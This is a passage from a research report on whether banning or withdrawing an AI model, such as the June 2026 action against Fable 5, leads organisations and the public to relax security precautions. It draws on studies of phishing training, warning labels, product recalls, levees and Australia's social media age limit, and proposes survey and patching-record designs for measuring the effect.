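In the second experiment, some of the 200 students learned that teaching staff could also read the profiles. This made them much less willing to answer intrusive questions if publication was uncertain, but made little difference if it was certain. Brandimarte and colleagues concluded that a feeling of control over publication had distracted people from considering who would read the profiles.

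In the third experiment, 134 students received questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. Students who could tick a box to permit publication released more answers than students who knew that any answer they gave would be published. One group's form also included a request to publish their sex, age and country of birth. Everyone in that group agreed, although those details make a person much easier to identify.

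These experiments measure disclosure, not harm, and Brandimarte and colleagues accept that there is no objective standard for how much the students should have revealed. A student who wants a lively profile may be right to answer. The results still show that people can focus on the part of a risk they control and neglect what others might do with their information. After a ban, people might similarly focus on the banned model and neglect other models. But a ban gives the public no new control, so if control caused the effect in these experiments, a ban should cause less of it.

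### Phishing training

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found the clearest sign of a security measure backfiring. Over 15 months, a large company sent imitation phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees. Half of them saw a training page with tips, a video and optional quizzes whenever they fell for one, and the other half saw no training. The trained half went on to perform 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, about 27 percent more than the 2,155 in the untrained half.

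Lain and colleagues suggested a false sense of security as one explanation. In a questionnaire after the experiment, 43 percent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent chose the statement "the company is protecting me from bad emails". Lain and colleagues left open whether respondents felt this way because they thought the page had just rescued them from a real attack or because they trusted the company's technology in general.

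The questionnaire is weak support for either explanation, because Lain and colleagues don't report whether the people who felt safe were the ones who fell for later emails. The feeling of safety and the extra mistakes could be unrelated.

Ho and colleagues tested phishing training on 19,789 employees over eight months. They randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked on a phishing link. On average, trained staff failed the phishing tests 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The best explanation for this small benefit is that few people read the material. Staff closed the training page immediately in 37 to 51 percent of sessions, depending on the type of training, and formally completed the training in only 24 percent.

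A training page is unlikely to reassure someone much if they close it at once, but each extra static page that people completed was associated with 18.5 percent higher odds of failing a later test. False reassurance could explain this, but so could the fact that only people who keep failing get the chance to complete several pages. Ho and colleagues doubt that repeated failure is the whole explanation, because people who completed several interactive exercises didn't show the same pattern. They suspect that the content of the static pages also mattered, but they did not measure whether people felt safer after reading them.

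Later work hasn't settled whether training helps:

- *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up to the study by Lain and colleagues, links falling for phishing more to inattention than to ignorance. Ho and colleagues report that training led to small improvements in the follow-up, but no more than emails that simply warned staff of the consequences of failing again.
- Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, reproduced the finding that training is ineffective on a large scale.
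- *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a 52 percent fall in susceptibility within six to eight months of continuous training. It also shows how staffing can affect the figures. Susceptibility fell to 3.1 percent during the summer holidays, when about a quarter of staff were away in any given week.
- Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, still describe the value of these exercises as a "hotly-debated topic".

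Training can fail to help without making anyone careless. Only Lain and colleagues' first trial gives much reason to suspect risk compensation, while the follow-up and the health system trial both found slight improvements. False reassurance may depend on how the training page is worded, as it seemed to with messages about COVID-19 immunity.

### Organisations, insurers and auditors

Organisations differ from individuals because the person who becomes less careful may not bear the loss. An employee who clicks on a bad link at work puts the employer's data at risk, much like the participants who ignored warnings on a borrowed laptop. But employers can set rules and check whether staff follow them, so employees have less freedom to be careless than they do at home.

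Insurance could create moral hazard for the organisation as a whole. Suppose a breach would cost a hospital $5 million, and a night shift monitoring the network lowers the yearly chance of a breach by 4 percentage points. The shift saves $200,000 a year on average, which is more than its $150,000 cost. If an insurer would pay 80 percent of the loss, the shift saves the hospital only $40,000 and the insurer $160,000. The hospital then has a financial reason to cancel the shift, even though the danger it guards against is unchanged.

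The insurer can prevent this by making the shift a condition of cover, or by taking $160,000 off the premium. Either works only if the insurer can check that someone is watching the network, which is harder than checking patching records.

It is hard to tell whether real companies spend less on security once they have insurance, because comparing insured and uninsured companies has the same weakness as the antivirus studies. Worried companies may buy more of both insurance and security, which would hide moral hazard, while companies that know their defences are poor may be the keenest to buy cover, which would exaggerate it. Renaud and Warkentin give a small example of the effect among consumers, citing interviews in which people were more willing to use credit cards online because their bank would refund any fraud. That may be sensible for the customer, but the bank bears the loss.

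An insurer's conditions also help only if the measures they require work. Ho and colleagues note that organisations run security training partly to satisfy regulators and insurers. At the health system, an average of 83.7 percent of employees were up to date with the compulsory annual course, and an auditor could easily verify their completion. But staff who had taken it recently were no less likely to fall for a phishing email than staff who had taken it long ago.

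Whether a course like this displaces more useful work depends on whose time it takes. If it lasted half an hour, 19,789 employees would spend nearly 10,000 hours a year on it. Most of those hours would come from nurses, doctors and administrators, who would not otherwise spend them fixing security flaws. Displacement is more likely inside the security team, where the same person may prepare audit evidence and fix flaws. Ho and colleagues did not measure how the security team spent its time.

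Some evidence suggests that organisations which do more of one kind of security work have better security overall. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on training had fewer incidents. This doesn't suggest that training generally crowds out other precautions. But well-run organisations probably do more training and more of everything else, so the training itself may have contributed little.

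Test results could falsely reassure managers more easily than they reassure staff. In the first month at the health system, 9.7 percent of employees fell for a phishing email, but by the eighth month 56 percent had failed at least once. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and fell for the eighth. A manager who saw one good monthly result might trust nine in ten employees to spot a phishing email and cut back on email filtering, even though that result measures only one round of attacks.

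### Which controls resemble a ban?

An email filter is a better model for a ban than antivirus software or training, because it removes some attacks before they reach anyone, while the other two give people protection of their own. Renaud and Warkentin suggest comparing two similar organisations, one that runs its own email and one that has moved to Google's service, which they consider better at detecting phishing. If staff at the second organisation knew about the better filter and clicked on a larger share of the phishing links that reached them than staff at the first did, that would suggest risk compensation. The main difficulty would be finding two organisations that were otherwise alike.

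The nearest evidence is a survey of 176 people by Zhang and colleagues, which Renaud and Warkentin describe. People who thought technology protected them well were less inclined to follow security policies. This is consistent with employees relaxing because they thought someone else had dealt with the threat. But the survey measured intentions, and in much of the COVID-19 research, measuring intentions exaggerated risk compensation. The relationship also seemed to depend on how much control people felt they had, so it may not have been a direct response to lower risk.

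Warning labels on suspicious emails resemble a ban because they single out some items and leave the rest unmarked. In Lain and colleagues' trial, employees who saw no warnings performed 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 for those who saw short warnings and 893 for those who saw detailed ones. The trial couldn't test whether the labels also made people trust unlabelled emails more, because the company put the new warnings on every imitation email that the warned groups received.

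Police takedowns of criminal networks are the closest match to AI model withdrawals and bans, because they remove an attacker's tool, make the news and leave everyone's defences unchanged. In January 2021, police in Europe and North America seized the servers of Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that spread malware by email, but it was active again by November. The ransomware group LockBit had a new website within a week of a police operation against it in February 2024. A company that relaxed its email defences after the Emotet takedown would have had to notice the network's return and tighten them again.

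Research on takedowns has focused on criminals, especially on how far attacks fall and how quickly they recover. Those figures don't measure whether defenders relaxed in the meantime. If defenders did relax, a larger share of the remaining attacks should have succeeded. But criminals who keep operating after a takedown may be more skilled than those who stop, which would raise the success rate even if defenders stayed just as careful.

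## What happened after other hazards were banned, recalled or walled off?

Removing one hazard has sometimes made people more wary of similar things and sometimes made them more trusting of what remained. These cases resemble a ban on an AI model more closely than seat belts or vaccines do, but most studies of them measured what people believed, bought or supported, and only a few measured precautions.

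### Does marking one item make the rest look safe?

After the 2016 US election, Facebook began tagging some false news stories as "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Fact-checkers can't examine everything, so most false stories never get a tag. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested whether readers would take a missing tag to mean that a story had passed a check.

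In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no tags, and the other saw tags on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a tag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These increases were about a third as large as the decrease for tagged headlines.

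Both effects are tiny, but untagged stories can greatly outnumber tagged ones. If fact-checkers tagged one false story in ten and the effects stayed the same size, the gains for the other nine would add up to about three times the loss for the tagged one. The effects probably wouldn't stay the same size, though, because a missing tag means less when tags are rare.

The second experiment used a more obvious warning and found larger effects. Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 people who sometimes shared political content online which headlines they would consider sharing. People who saw no labels said they would consider sharing 29.8 percent of the false headlines. In a second group, most false headlines had a red "FALSE" stamp, and people would consider sharing 16.1 percent of the stamped ones but 36.2 percent of the false ones without a stamp. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most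 of the true headlines, and was slightly less willing to share the unstamped headlines than the group that saw no stamps.

It was reasonable for participants to trust the unstamped headlines more, because they knew that fact-checkers had looked at three quarters of the headlines. Of the 20 headlines without a "FALSE" stamp, 16 were true, compared with half of the headlines shown to the group that saw no stamps. The other four were false headlines that nobody had checked, and for those the extra trust was misplaced.

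The same reasoning can apply to AI models. Suppose a hospital thinks one model in five is dangerous. If it believes the government has tested a tenth of all models and withdrawn the dangerous ones, the chance that a model still on sale is dangerous is about 18 percent. If it believes the government has tested three quarters, the chance is about 6 percent. A ban is therefore more reassuring when people think the government has tested more models. When the American government acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its testing scheme was voluntary and less than two weeks old, so a hospital had little reason to assume that officials had cleared the other models.

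Explaining this may not prevent the mistake. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the implied truth effect persists when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. In Pennycook's second experiment, too, participants knew that a headline without a stamp might not have been checked.

Labels on AI-generated content could also make unlabelled content more believable, but researchers have mostly studied the items that carry the labels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which a random sample of British adults saw the same text, half with a label saying it was AI-generated and half without. The label made the text seem less accurate but had little other effect. The group without the label saw no labelled text, so the experiment couldn't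 show whether labelling some texts makes others more believable.

A better test would be a genuine photograph with a false caption. The photograph would have no AI label, and it might look more trustworthy next to labelled images. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels and misinformation, notes that an earlier comparison of label designs could not examine this because all its images were AI-generated and misleading.

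There is some evidence that people judge AI content by what surrounds it. The 2026 paper on face evaluation describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues used only human-written Airbnb host profiles. Participants trusted a profile less when it was attributed to AI, but only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. This suggests that a warning about one model would affect opinions of other models most when people compare them side by side, as a company choosing a new supplier would.

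### Toy recalls and drug withdrawals

A product recall resembles a model withdrawal more than a label does, because the product leaves the shops. In 2007, US regulators issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, 80 percent more than the year before, according to NBER's *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls*. Many of the toys had too much lead in their paint, and almost all came from China.

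*Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) found that toy companies with no recalls also suffered large losses in sales, which suggests that the recalls didn't reassure parents about the toys still on the shelves. Companies with recalls sold fewer toys of the affected types than of other types, but a recall of one type didn't seem to further reduce sales of the same company's unrelated toys. An earlier version of the research, from 2009, also found signs of industry-wide damage in toy companies' share prices.

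This pattern suggests that parents worried more about a cause that toys had in common, such as lead paint or poorly supervised factories, than about particular companies. Sales figures can't confirm what parents were thinking, and recalls are harder to identify as the cause of an industry-wide loss than of a difference between two companies. Still, this is the clearest example of a warning effect among these cases, and the effect extended to products that regulators had not touched.

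Parents who bought fewer toys after the 2007 recalls may not have taken more care. A worried parent might have bought a book instead and stopped checking the toys already at home. The 2007 recalls also came in a long series with a common theme, whereas a single withdrawal could look like one company's mistake.

Withdrawing a drug can lead some patients to quit similar drugs and others to switch to them. In September 1997, the diet drugs fenfluramine, half of the popular combination fen-phen, and dexfenfluramine left the American market after reports that they damaged heart valves. Cawley and Rizzo (2005) found signs that patients taking the remaining diet drugs became more likely to quit, but total use of those drugs rose, presumably because many people switched to them from the withdrawn ones.

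Total use alone would not have shown that some people quit. The figures for ChatGPT in South Korea after the ban on DeepSeek downloads have the same problem, because people switching from DeepSeek could have hidden the loss of existing ChatGPT users.

*Spillover effects of prescription drug withdrawals* (Cawley and Rizzo, 2008) extended the research to withdrawals in six drug classes between 1997 and 2001. Results varied by class, but overall the evidence that a withdrawal harmed the remaining drugs was stronger than the evidence that it helped them. The fen-phen result therefore looks like an exception, possibly because demand for diet pills was unusually strong.

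When a drug is withdrawn, a doctor has to prescribe the replacement and may know whether the remaining drugs have the same fault. Few people who lose an AI model have an adviser like that, although a large company's security team could fill the role.

### Replacements that share the fault

A replacement can cancel the benefit of a ban if it has the same fault as the banned product, which chemists call "regrettable substitution". Bisphenol A, a chemical that can interfere with hormones, was common in the heat-sensitive paper used for till receipts. The European Union restricted it in that paper from January 2020. Many paper makers switched to a close relative, bisphenol S, which the European Chemicals Agency added to its list of substances of very high concern in 2023.

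If a cashier wore gloves because of BPA and took them off after the restriction, this risk compensation would add to the harm from the substitute. A "BPA-free" label could encourage her to take them off, because it is true but gives no information about the substitute.

Sometimes people replace a restricted hazard with a much worse one. American states set up prescription databases so that doctors could spot patients collecting opioids from several sources. *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy during the Opioid Epidemic* explains the concern that people who were already addicted would turn to heroin and fentanyl instead, a shift known as the "balloon effect". Deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids rose sevenfold after 2012, though this alone doesn't show how much the databases contributed. People who switched still needed a drug, so a warning would probably not have stopped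 them.

### Did Australian parents supervise less?

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Many parents were already policing social media at home, so the law is an unusually direct test of whether people relax their own precautions when the government blocks a hazard.

The regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and one parent of each, just before the age limit began and again in March and April 2026. *Early days, early insights* (eSafety, 2026) reports that among children who said they had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parent didn't know about it rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent. The share rose from 35.4 to 49.1 percent for children aged 10 to 12, and from 20.2 to 33.2 percent for girls. The increases for boys and for older children were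 smaller and could have been due to chance.

Parents did not become less aware of their children's use of messaging services, online games or AI chatbots, so something had changed about social media in particular. Parents were unlikely to have been paying less attention in general or answering the second survey less carefully.

eSafety suggests three possible explanations:

- Children may have started hiding their social media use.
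- Parents may have assumed that their children had stopped because of the law.
- Parents may have been unusually alert during the first survey, when the coming age limit was all over the news, and then gone back to normal.

Parents would be falsely reassured only if they assumed their children had stopped, and this would lead to risk compensation only if they also supervised less because of it. The survey doesn't settle which explanation is right. One parent complained that a child had deleted the apps and then started using them again "sneakily behind our backs", which fits the first explanation. Parents reported no change in how often they negotiated rules with their children or gave them other kinds of support. This counts against a general decline in supervision, though parents could have discussed the rules as often as before and stopped checking their children's phones.

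Parents who assumed the law had dealt with the problem were mostly wrong. The share of children with an account on a restricted platform fell only from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, and the share who used one, with or without an account, fell from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Half of the children who still had an account said a platform had never asked them to confirm their age.

Parents of 10- to 12-year-olds also reported arguing less with their children about using social media, but the children reported no such change. eSafety thinks some of these parents may have seen less conflict because they saw less of what their children were doing.

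Some parents have described risk compensation. EFTM (2026), an Australian technology website, surveyed 426 parents in April and reported that some had relaxed because they assumed the government had dealt with the problem. This is better evidence than eSafety's of why parents relaxed, since they gave the reason themselves, but the survey was small and its respondents may not be typical.

The age limit has also removed some protection directly. A parent quoted in Mediaweek's *Social media ban falls flat but parents urge government to fix it* said that a platform used to filter content for their daughter based on her age, but now treats her as over 16, leaving the parent with "no controls at all". Security teams suffered a similar loss when their scanner disappeared with Fable 5.

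Other figures suggest that many parents stayed involved. About six months after the law took effect, 67 percent of parents said they were monitoring their children's social media use, and 87 percent of teenagers had discussed the ban at home, according to The Nightly's *Majority of teens still using social media despite Federal Government ban*. Without a matching figure from before the ban, the 67 percent doesn't show whether monitoring increased. The conversations are more clearly a response to the law, and a sort of precaution.

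Survey results differ on how safe Australians felt. IT Brief Australia's *Australians doubt under-16 social media ban boosts safety* (2026) reports that only 6 percent believed in February that online spaces had become safer and more suitable for children. YouGov found that 59 percent thought the ban had been effective so far. The questions differ enough to explain part of the gap, because someone can think a law has had some effect without thinking that the internet is now safe.

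Australia's social media ban may have benefited children less than people believed. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Australia Social Media Ban* (2026) draws on surveys of about 2,000 people before the ban and 2,000 after it. Most parents and children reported good effects on children's mental health, although half of the children had kept at least some of their accounts. eSafety asked the same children before and after the ban about their sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing, and found no change.

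Together, the surveys show that some parents lost track of their children's social media use after the ban began, and suggest that reassurance was one cause. They don't show how much of the ten-point rise was due to reassurance. The 12-month survey will be larger, but the same law covers every child in Australia, so eSafety will still have no unaffected group for comparison.

### Building behind the levee

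Floods provide the longest-running example of public protection changing private behaviour. In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), the American geographer Gilbert White argued that building flood walls was not enough, because people respond by moving into the protected area. A levee, an embankment that keeps a river in its channel, stops the small floods that would have reminded people of the danger. The town behind it grows, so a flood that tops the levee destroys much more. Researchers call this the levee effect.

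Suppose 100 houses stand on land that floods once every ten years, so an average of ten houses flood per year. A levee that stops all but a once-a-century flood reduces the average to one. If another 900 families then build houses behind the levee, the average returns to ten, fully offsetting the levee's reduction. Each flood that does occur now hits 1,000 houses instead of 100.

But counting flooded houses alone makes the result look worse than it is, because each family's risk is still only a tenth of what the first residents faced, and 900 families have homes they wanted. Whether the levee was a mistake depends on where those families would otherwise have lived and who pays for the damage.

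New Orleans is the best-known case. After Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of the city in 1965, Congress approved a larger system of levees. *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (Burby, 2006) reports that only 21 percent of the benefits used to justify the project came from protecting existing buildings, while 79 percent came from new development that the levees would make possible. When the levees failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, about 80 percent of the city flooded.

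The planners had counted on people building behind the levees, so they foresaw this reaction. Such planning also makes the levee effect hard to measure. If governments put levees where they expect towns to grow, growth behind a levee doesn't prove that the levee caused it.

Official rules can produce the same result without anyone feeling safer, as they do with flood insurance. In the United States, people with federally backed mortgages must buy flood insurance if their home is in an area with at least a 1 percent chance of flooding each year, which adds up to at least 26 percent over a 30-year mortgage. Once the authorities accept that a levee protects against a flood with a 1 percent yearly chance, the land behind it no longer counts as high-risk and the requirement lapses. A family may then drop its policy to save money, without having thought about the levee at all.

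Official flood maps can also falsely reassure people. For *Flood risk perception in lands "protected" by 100-year levees* (2012), Ludy and Kondolf surveyed residents of a new housing development on low-lying land behind levees in Stockton, California. Most had university degrees, but the residents didn't understand that they could be flooded. No one was required to tell them, because they did not officially live on a floodplain.

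A ban on an AI model could similarly reduce precautions if an insurer or regulator dropped a requirement because of it. If an insurer stopped asking hospitals for a night shift once the most dangerous model was gone, hospitals would cut the shift whether or not their security teams felt safer. No insurer is known to have done this after June 2026. But a change to a form or contract could last longer than a change in how safe people feel, and it would affect every client at once.

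Growing reliance on AI is a closer match to the new houses. A bank that believes regulators will remove any dangerous model may connect AI agents to more of its systems. It might keep every existing precaution and still have more to lose when those precautions fail.

### Does a small fix weaken support for a large one?

Protection can also reduce political support for further protection. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this in 2019 with a carbon tax and a "nudge", a small change in how people are offered a choice. The nudge would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. About 70 percent of participants supported the carbon tax at first, but only 53 percent did once the nudge was also on offer, according to Mother Jones' *Support for Climate Change Policies Is a Mile Wide* (2019). A second round gave similar results.

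Offering a nudge reduced support for a carbon tax across six experiments, including one with people involved in making policy. Hagmann told Carnegie Mellon University that many people seemed to view nudges as substitutes for a carbon tax, although their designers had meant them as complements. The researchers thought the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. When they disclosed how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less expensive, the loss of support disappeared, and people still liked the nudge.

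Banning one AI model could have the same appeal to a legislator. It is quick, costs the government little, and looks decisive next to years of paying for inspectors and testing laboratories. The carbon tax result suggests that a ban is most likely to weaken support for the larger programme when the two are discussed together and nobody mentions how little the ban does. But survey respondents gave up nothing by supporting a policy, and a 17-point drop in their support needn't mean that a real law would fail.

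Research on geoengineering has given more varied results. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some scientists were reluctant even to study it because they feared the public would lose interest in cutting emissions.

One experiment found the opposite of risk compensation. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz gave more than 650 people in Germany a chance to pay for reductions in carbon emissions. Those who had first learned about spraying particles into the atmosphere paid for more reductions than those who hadn't, apparently because the idea alarmed them. This result deserves extra weight because participants decided whether to spend money, while most of the other studies asked only for opinions.

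*Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan and colleagues, 2015), a study of about 3,000 people in two countries, also found no sign of complacency. Participants who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than a control group.

Other experiments support the original fear. In a study of 984 Americans, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) told some participants about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Learning about certain methods made climate change seem less threatening, which lowered support for cutting emissions. Reading about planting forests did not have this effect.

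How the technology is described may explain part of the disagreement. In *Framing of geoengineering affects support for climate change mitigation* (2019), Raimi and colleagues found that describing geoengineering as a major solution made people worry less and reduced their support for cutting emissions. Describing it as a disaster also reduced support, while calling it a partial solution reduced support less.

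The German result probably doesn't fully apply to AI bans. Filling the sky with particles is frightening in itself, so people can react to the remedy as well as to the problem. Switching off a chatbot frightens hardly anyone, so if a ban alarms people, it must be because it reveals that the danger was worse than they had thought.

### When does the warning win?

A ban can change people's beliefs about both how common a danger is and how much of it the authorities have already found, and these changes can have opposite effects on caution. Suppose the hospital that thought one AI model in five was dangerous hears of a ban and now thinks the true figure was three in ten before any removals. If it also believes that officials have tested a tenth of all models and removed the dangerous ones, it will put the chance that a remaining model is dangerous at about 28 percent, up from 20, and should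 become more careful. If it believes that they have tested three quarters, it will put the chance at about 10 percent and may relax. If it believes that they have tested about 42 percent, its estimate will stay at 20 percent.

The toy recalls fit the first case. Each new recall was evidence that the problem was widespread, and parents had little reason to think inspectors had found all the lead paint. The false headlines fit the second. Participants already knew fake news existed, so they learned little from the stamps about how common it was, and the researchers had told them that most of the headlines had been checked. Australia's age limit also fits the second, because the law applied to all the main platforms and parents could easily assume it had closed them to children.

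By this reasoning, withdrawing one model because of a fault that its rivals share should make informed people more careful. This matches the security professionals' reaction in June 2026, when they insisted that other models could do the same things. People are more likely to feel reassured after a broad ban, or after a regulator announces that it has examined the whole market. Those who know that something dangerous was removed, but not why, are also more likely to feel reassured.

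Alarm doesn't always lead to the right precaution, though. Parents could respond to the toy recalls by not buying toys, and patients could stop taking a drug. A frightened hospital can likewise stop using AI products, but that won't protect it from attackers who use them. For that, it would have to patch its software faster or monitor its network more closely, and both cost more than not buying a product.

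The effects of reassurance may also last longer than those of alarm. Worry tends to fade, as it did among Swedish drivers after the country switched to driving on the right. Houses built behind a levee remain, and a relaxed insurance rule stays in force until somebody rewrites it. An organisation that used a ban to justify a smaller security budget could therefore be more careful in the month after the ban and less careful two years later.

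## How could the effect be measured at the next withdrawal?

Researchers could measure risk compensation at the next withdrawal if they prepared the study beforehand. A government can order a model offline within hours, and it is then too late to record how worried security managers were the day before. A survey experiment can run at any time because participants only have to imagine a ban. Patching records show what organisations did, but they are much harder to interpret.

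### A survey experiment

In an experiment, security managers and members of the public would read about an AI model that helps attackers break into computers. A random half would also read that the government had taken the model off the market. The managers would then divide a budget among patching, monitoring, backups and things unrelated to security, while members of the public would choose which precautions to keep. The budget includes unrelated items so that managers who feel safer can move money out of security. Because the halves are chosen at random, a clear difference between them would show that the news of the ban caused it.

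The experiment needs a lot of people. Suppose 50 percent of those who read only about the threat would keep a precaution, and researchers want to detect a fall to 45 percent. They usually accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and want an 80 percent chance (the "power") of detecting a real one. The number needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.50 − 0.45)² ≈ 1,560

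The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. It is easy to recruit 3,120 members of the public but hard to recruit that many security managers. BCG's survey in March 2026 reached 302 security chiefs. A sample that size, split into two groups of 151, could reliably detect a fall from 50 percent to about 34 percent, but not a smaller one.

The US National Academies advise investigators running HIV prevention trials to consider how large and long-lasting an effect has to be to matter. For a ban, that depends on how much of the threat it removes. If organisations that drop a precaution suffer twice as much harm as those that keep it, a fall in the share keeping it from 50 to 45 percent raises total harm by about 3 percent. That increase would cancel nearly two thirds of the benefit of a ban that removed 5 percent of the threat, but less than a tenth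 of the benefit if the ban removed 30 percent.

The main weakness, as in the COVID-19 surveys, is that people may not do what they say. Their answers may also depend on how effective they think the protection is. *Will HIV Vaccination Reshape HIV Risk Behavior Networks?* asked drug users how they would behave after a vaccination, and told them all that the vaccine was 90 percent effective so that they would imagine the same level of protection. A survey about a ban could tell some participants that it stops a tenth of attacks and others that it stops half. If the second group said they would drop more precautions, people would be responding to how much protection they thought they had.

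Princeton University's *"Gold-Standard" Clinical Trials Fail to Capture How Personal Behavior Changes Influence Treatment* (2015) describes a similar proposal by medical researchers to randomise both who gets a drug in a trial and how likely each patient is to get it. This separates the effect of belief from the effect of treatment.

Managers may also hide careless choices. One remedy is a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Researchers then compare the counts for lists with and without the sensitive statement. *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, a trial in Senegal, used a version of this method, but it reduced the study's statistical power so much that the researchers didn't rely on it for their main result. Another confidential method gave about the same answers as asking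 directly, which could mean that the women were already answering honestly or that the method didn't make them more honest.

### Sending the news to real organisations

A software company could add one true sentence about the withdrawal to a random half of its security notices, then compare how quickly the two groups of customers install the fix. This would measure real behaviour with random assignment. *Learning That Circumcision Is Protective against HIV*, a study of risk compensation in Cape Town, recommends randomising information and measuring people's beliefs before and after they receive it.

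Comparing customers who were emailed about the withdrawal with those who weren't would probably underestimate the effect, because many in the second group would have seen the news anyway. Colleagues also forward emails, so the company should assign whole organisations to each group, not individual staff.

There is also an ethical problem, because researchers would put customers in danger if the sentence made them careless. Withholding information can be just as hard to justify. *Do Women Using Long-Acting Reversible Contraception Reduce Condom Use?* says that investigators can't delay giving women a contraceptive they would normally receive, and CISA could hardly delay a warning to half its readers. Adding a sentence about public news is easier to defend, especially if the notice also says that the fix is urgent, but that reminder might remove the effect the researchers want to measure.

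A weekly survey would help with any of these designs. Researchers could ask a new random sample of managers each time how likely they think a serious attack is and which precautions they are taking, then compare the answers from the weeks before and after a withdrawal. *Risk Compensation*, a paper on safety interventions, criticizes earlier research because most studies used accident totals and the studies of individuals failed to measure how much risk people felt.

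Researchers should not simply compare managers who feel safer with managers who don't, because the two groups may have differed before the withdrawal. *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* (Dunn and Glidden, 2015) describes an analysis that compared 553 people who thought they were taking a real HIV-prevention drug with 223 who thought they were taking a placebo. The first group had more sexual partners of the relevant kind before the trial began. The analysis also had to leave out 1,429 people who hadn't guessed which they were taking.

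The questions should be short as well. In the PROUD trial, which gave some participants the drug at once and others a year later, few people completed the monthly questionnaires and daily diaries, especially in the group still waiting for the drug.

### Patching records before and after a withdrawal

In a natural experiment, researchers could compare organisations that saw a lot of news coverage of the withdrawal with organisations that saw less. Suppose that before a ban, both groups leave 35 percent of serious flaws open after four weeks. During the ban, the figure rises to 41 percent in the high-coverage group and 39 percent in the other. A surge in new flaws could explain the four-point rise that both groups share, leaving two points that might be due to reassurance. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether this was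 true in earlier months, but they can't be sure about the month of the ban.

Exposure could mean local press coverage, or whether an organisation's staff opened a bulletin about the withdrawal. It should not mean having used the model, because organisations that used it also lost a tool.

CISA's list of exploited flaws provides a useful start date for measuring how long fixes take, but it doesn't record when anyone installed one. To be listed, a flaw needs an official identification number, evidence that attackers have used it and an available remedy, according to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, point out that the date of a fix is specific to each organisation and isn't public. The listing dates are also a poor guide to when attacks began, because CISA listed 287 flaws on the first day and attackers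 had been using some of them for years.

CISA's list may itself change how fast organisations patch. The security company Bitsight found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw, about three and a half times faster than for other flaws, The Record reported. Critical flaws were fixed 2.6 times faster if they were listed, while for medium ones there was almost no difference, according to Dark Reading. If CISA listed more critical flaws after a withdrawal, organisations could appear more careful without having changed their behaviour.

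Internet scans can supply the missing dates by showing when a public-facing server stops running a vulnerable version of a program, but they miss most laptops and internal systems. Bitsight (2024) says its researchers have already measured how CISA's alerts affect the speed of fixes, and the same approach could measure the effect of news of a ban. CISA also scans federal agencies, and it says its June directive requires them to maintain its access for these scans and to confirm their internet addresses every quarter. An agency that reports a forgotten server may therefore look worse because its records have improved.

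Scanners inside organisations cover more machines. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than one billion anonymous patching records from customers of the security company Qualys. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of listed flaws still open after 28 days rose from 27 to 35 percent because the number of cases grew by 78 percent. The median time from finding a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days, and organisations closed more flaws than in any earlier year. The rising share alone could therefore be mistaken for growing carelessness.

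The nine-day median could also mislead if it covers only fixed flaws, because it would leave out those that teams never got to. Researchers therefore need to record new flaws, fixes and the remaining backlog together.

Measuring the effect also requires knowing how hard each organisation looked for flaws. In the PROUD trial, 57 percent of people who got the drug at once were diagnosed with a bacterial sexually transmitted infection, compared with 50 percent of those who waited, but there was no evidence of a difference after adjusting for the number of tests. A company that starts scanning its network more often will likewise find more open flaws.

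Automatic updates can hide a response to the withdrawal because they continue however safe a computer's owner feels. But *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) cites a study in which half of vulnerable computers were still unpatched 45 days after a flaw became public, even though automatic updating was available. Researchers should look separately at fixes that someone has to approve. They could also track security settings, such as whether a remote login page is open to the internet, which depend less on how many new flaws a team has to fix.

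### Why June 2026 was a weak test

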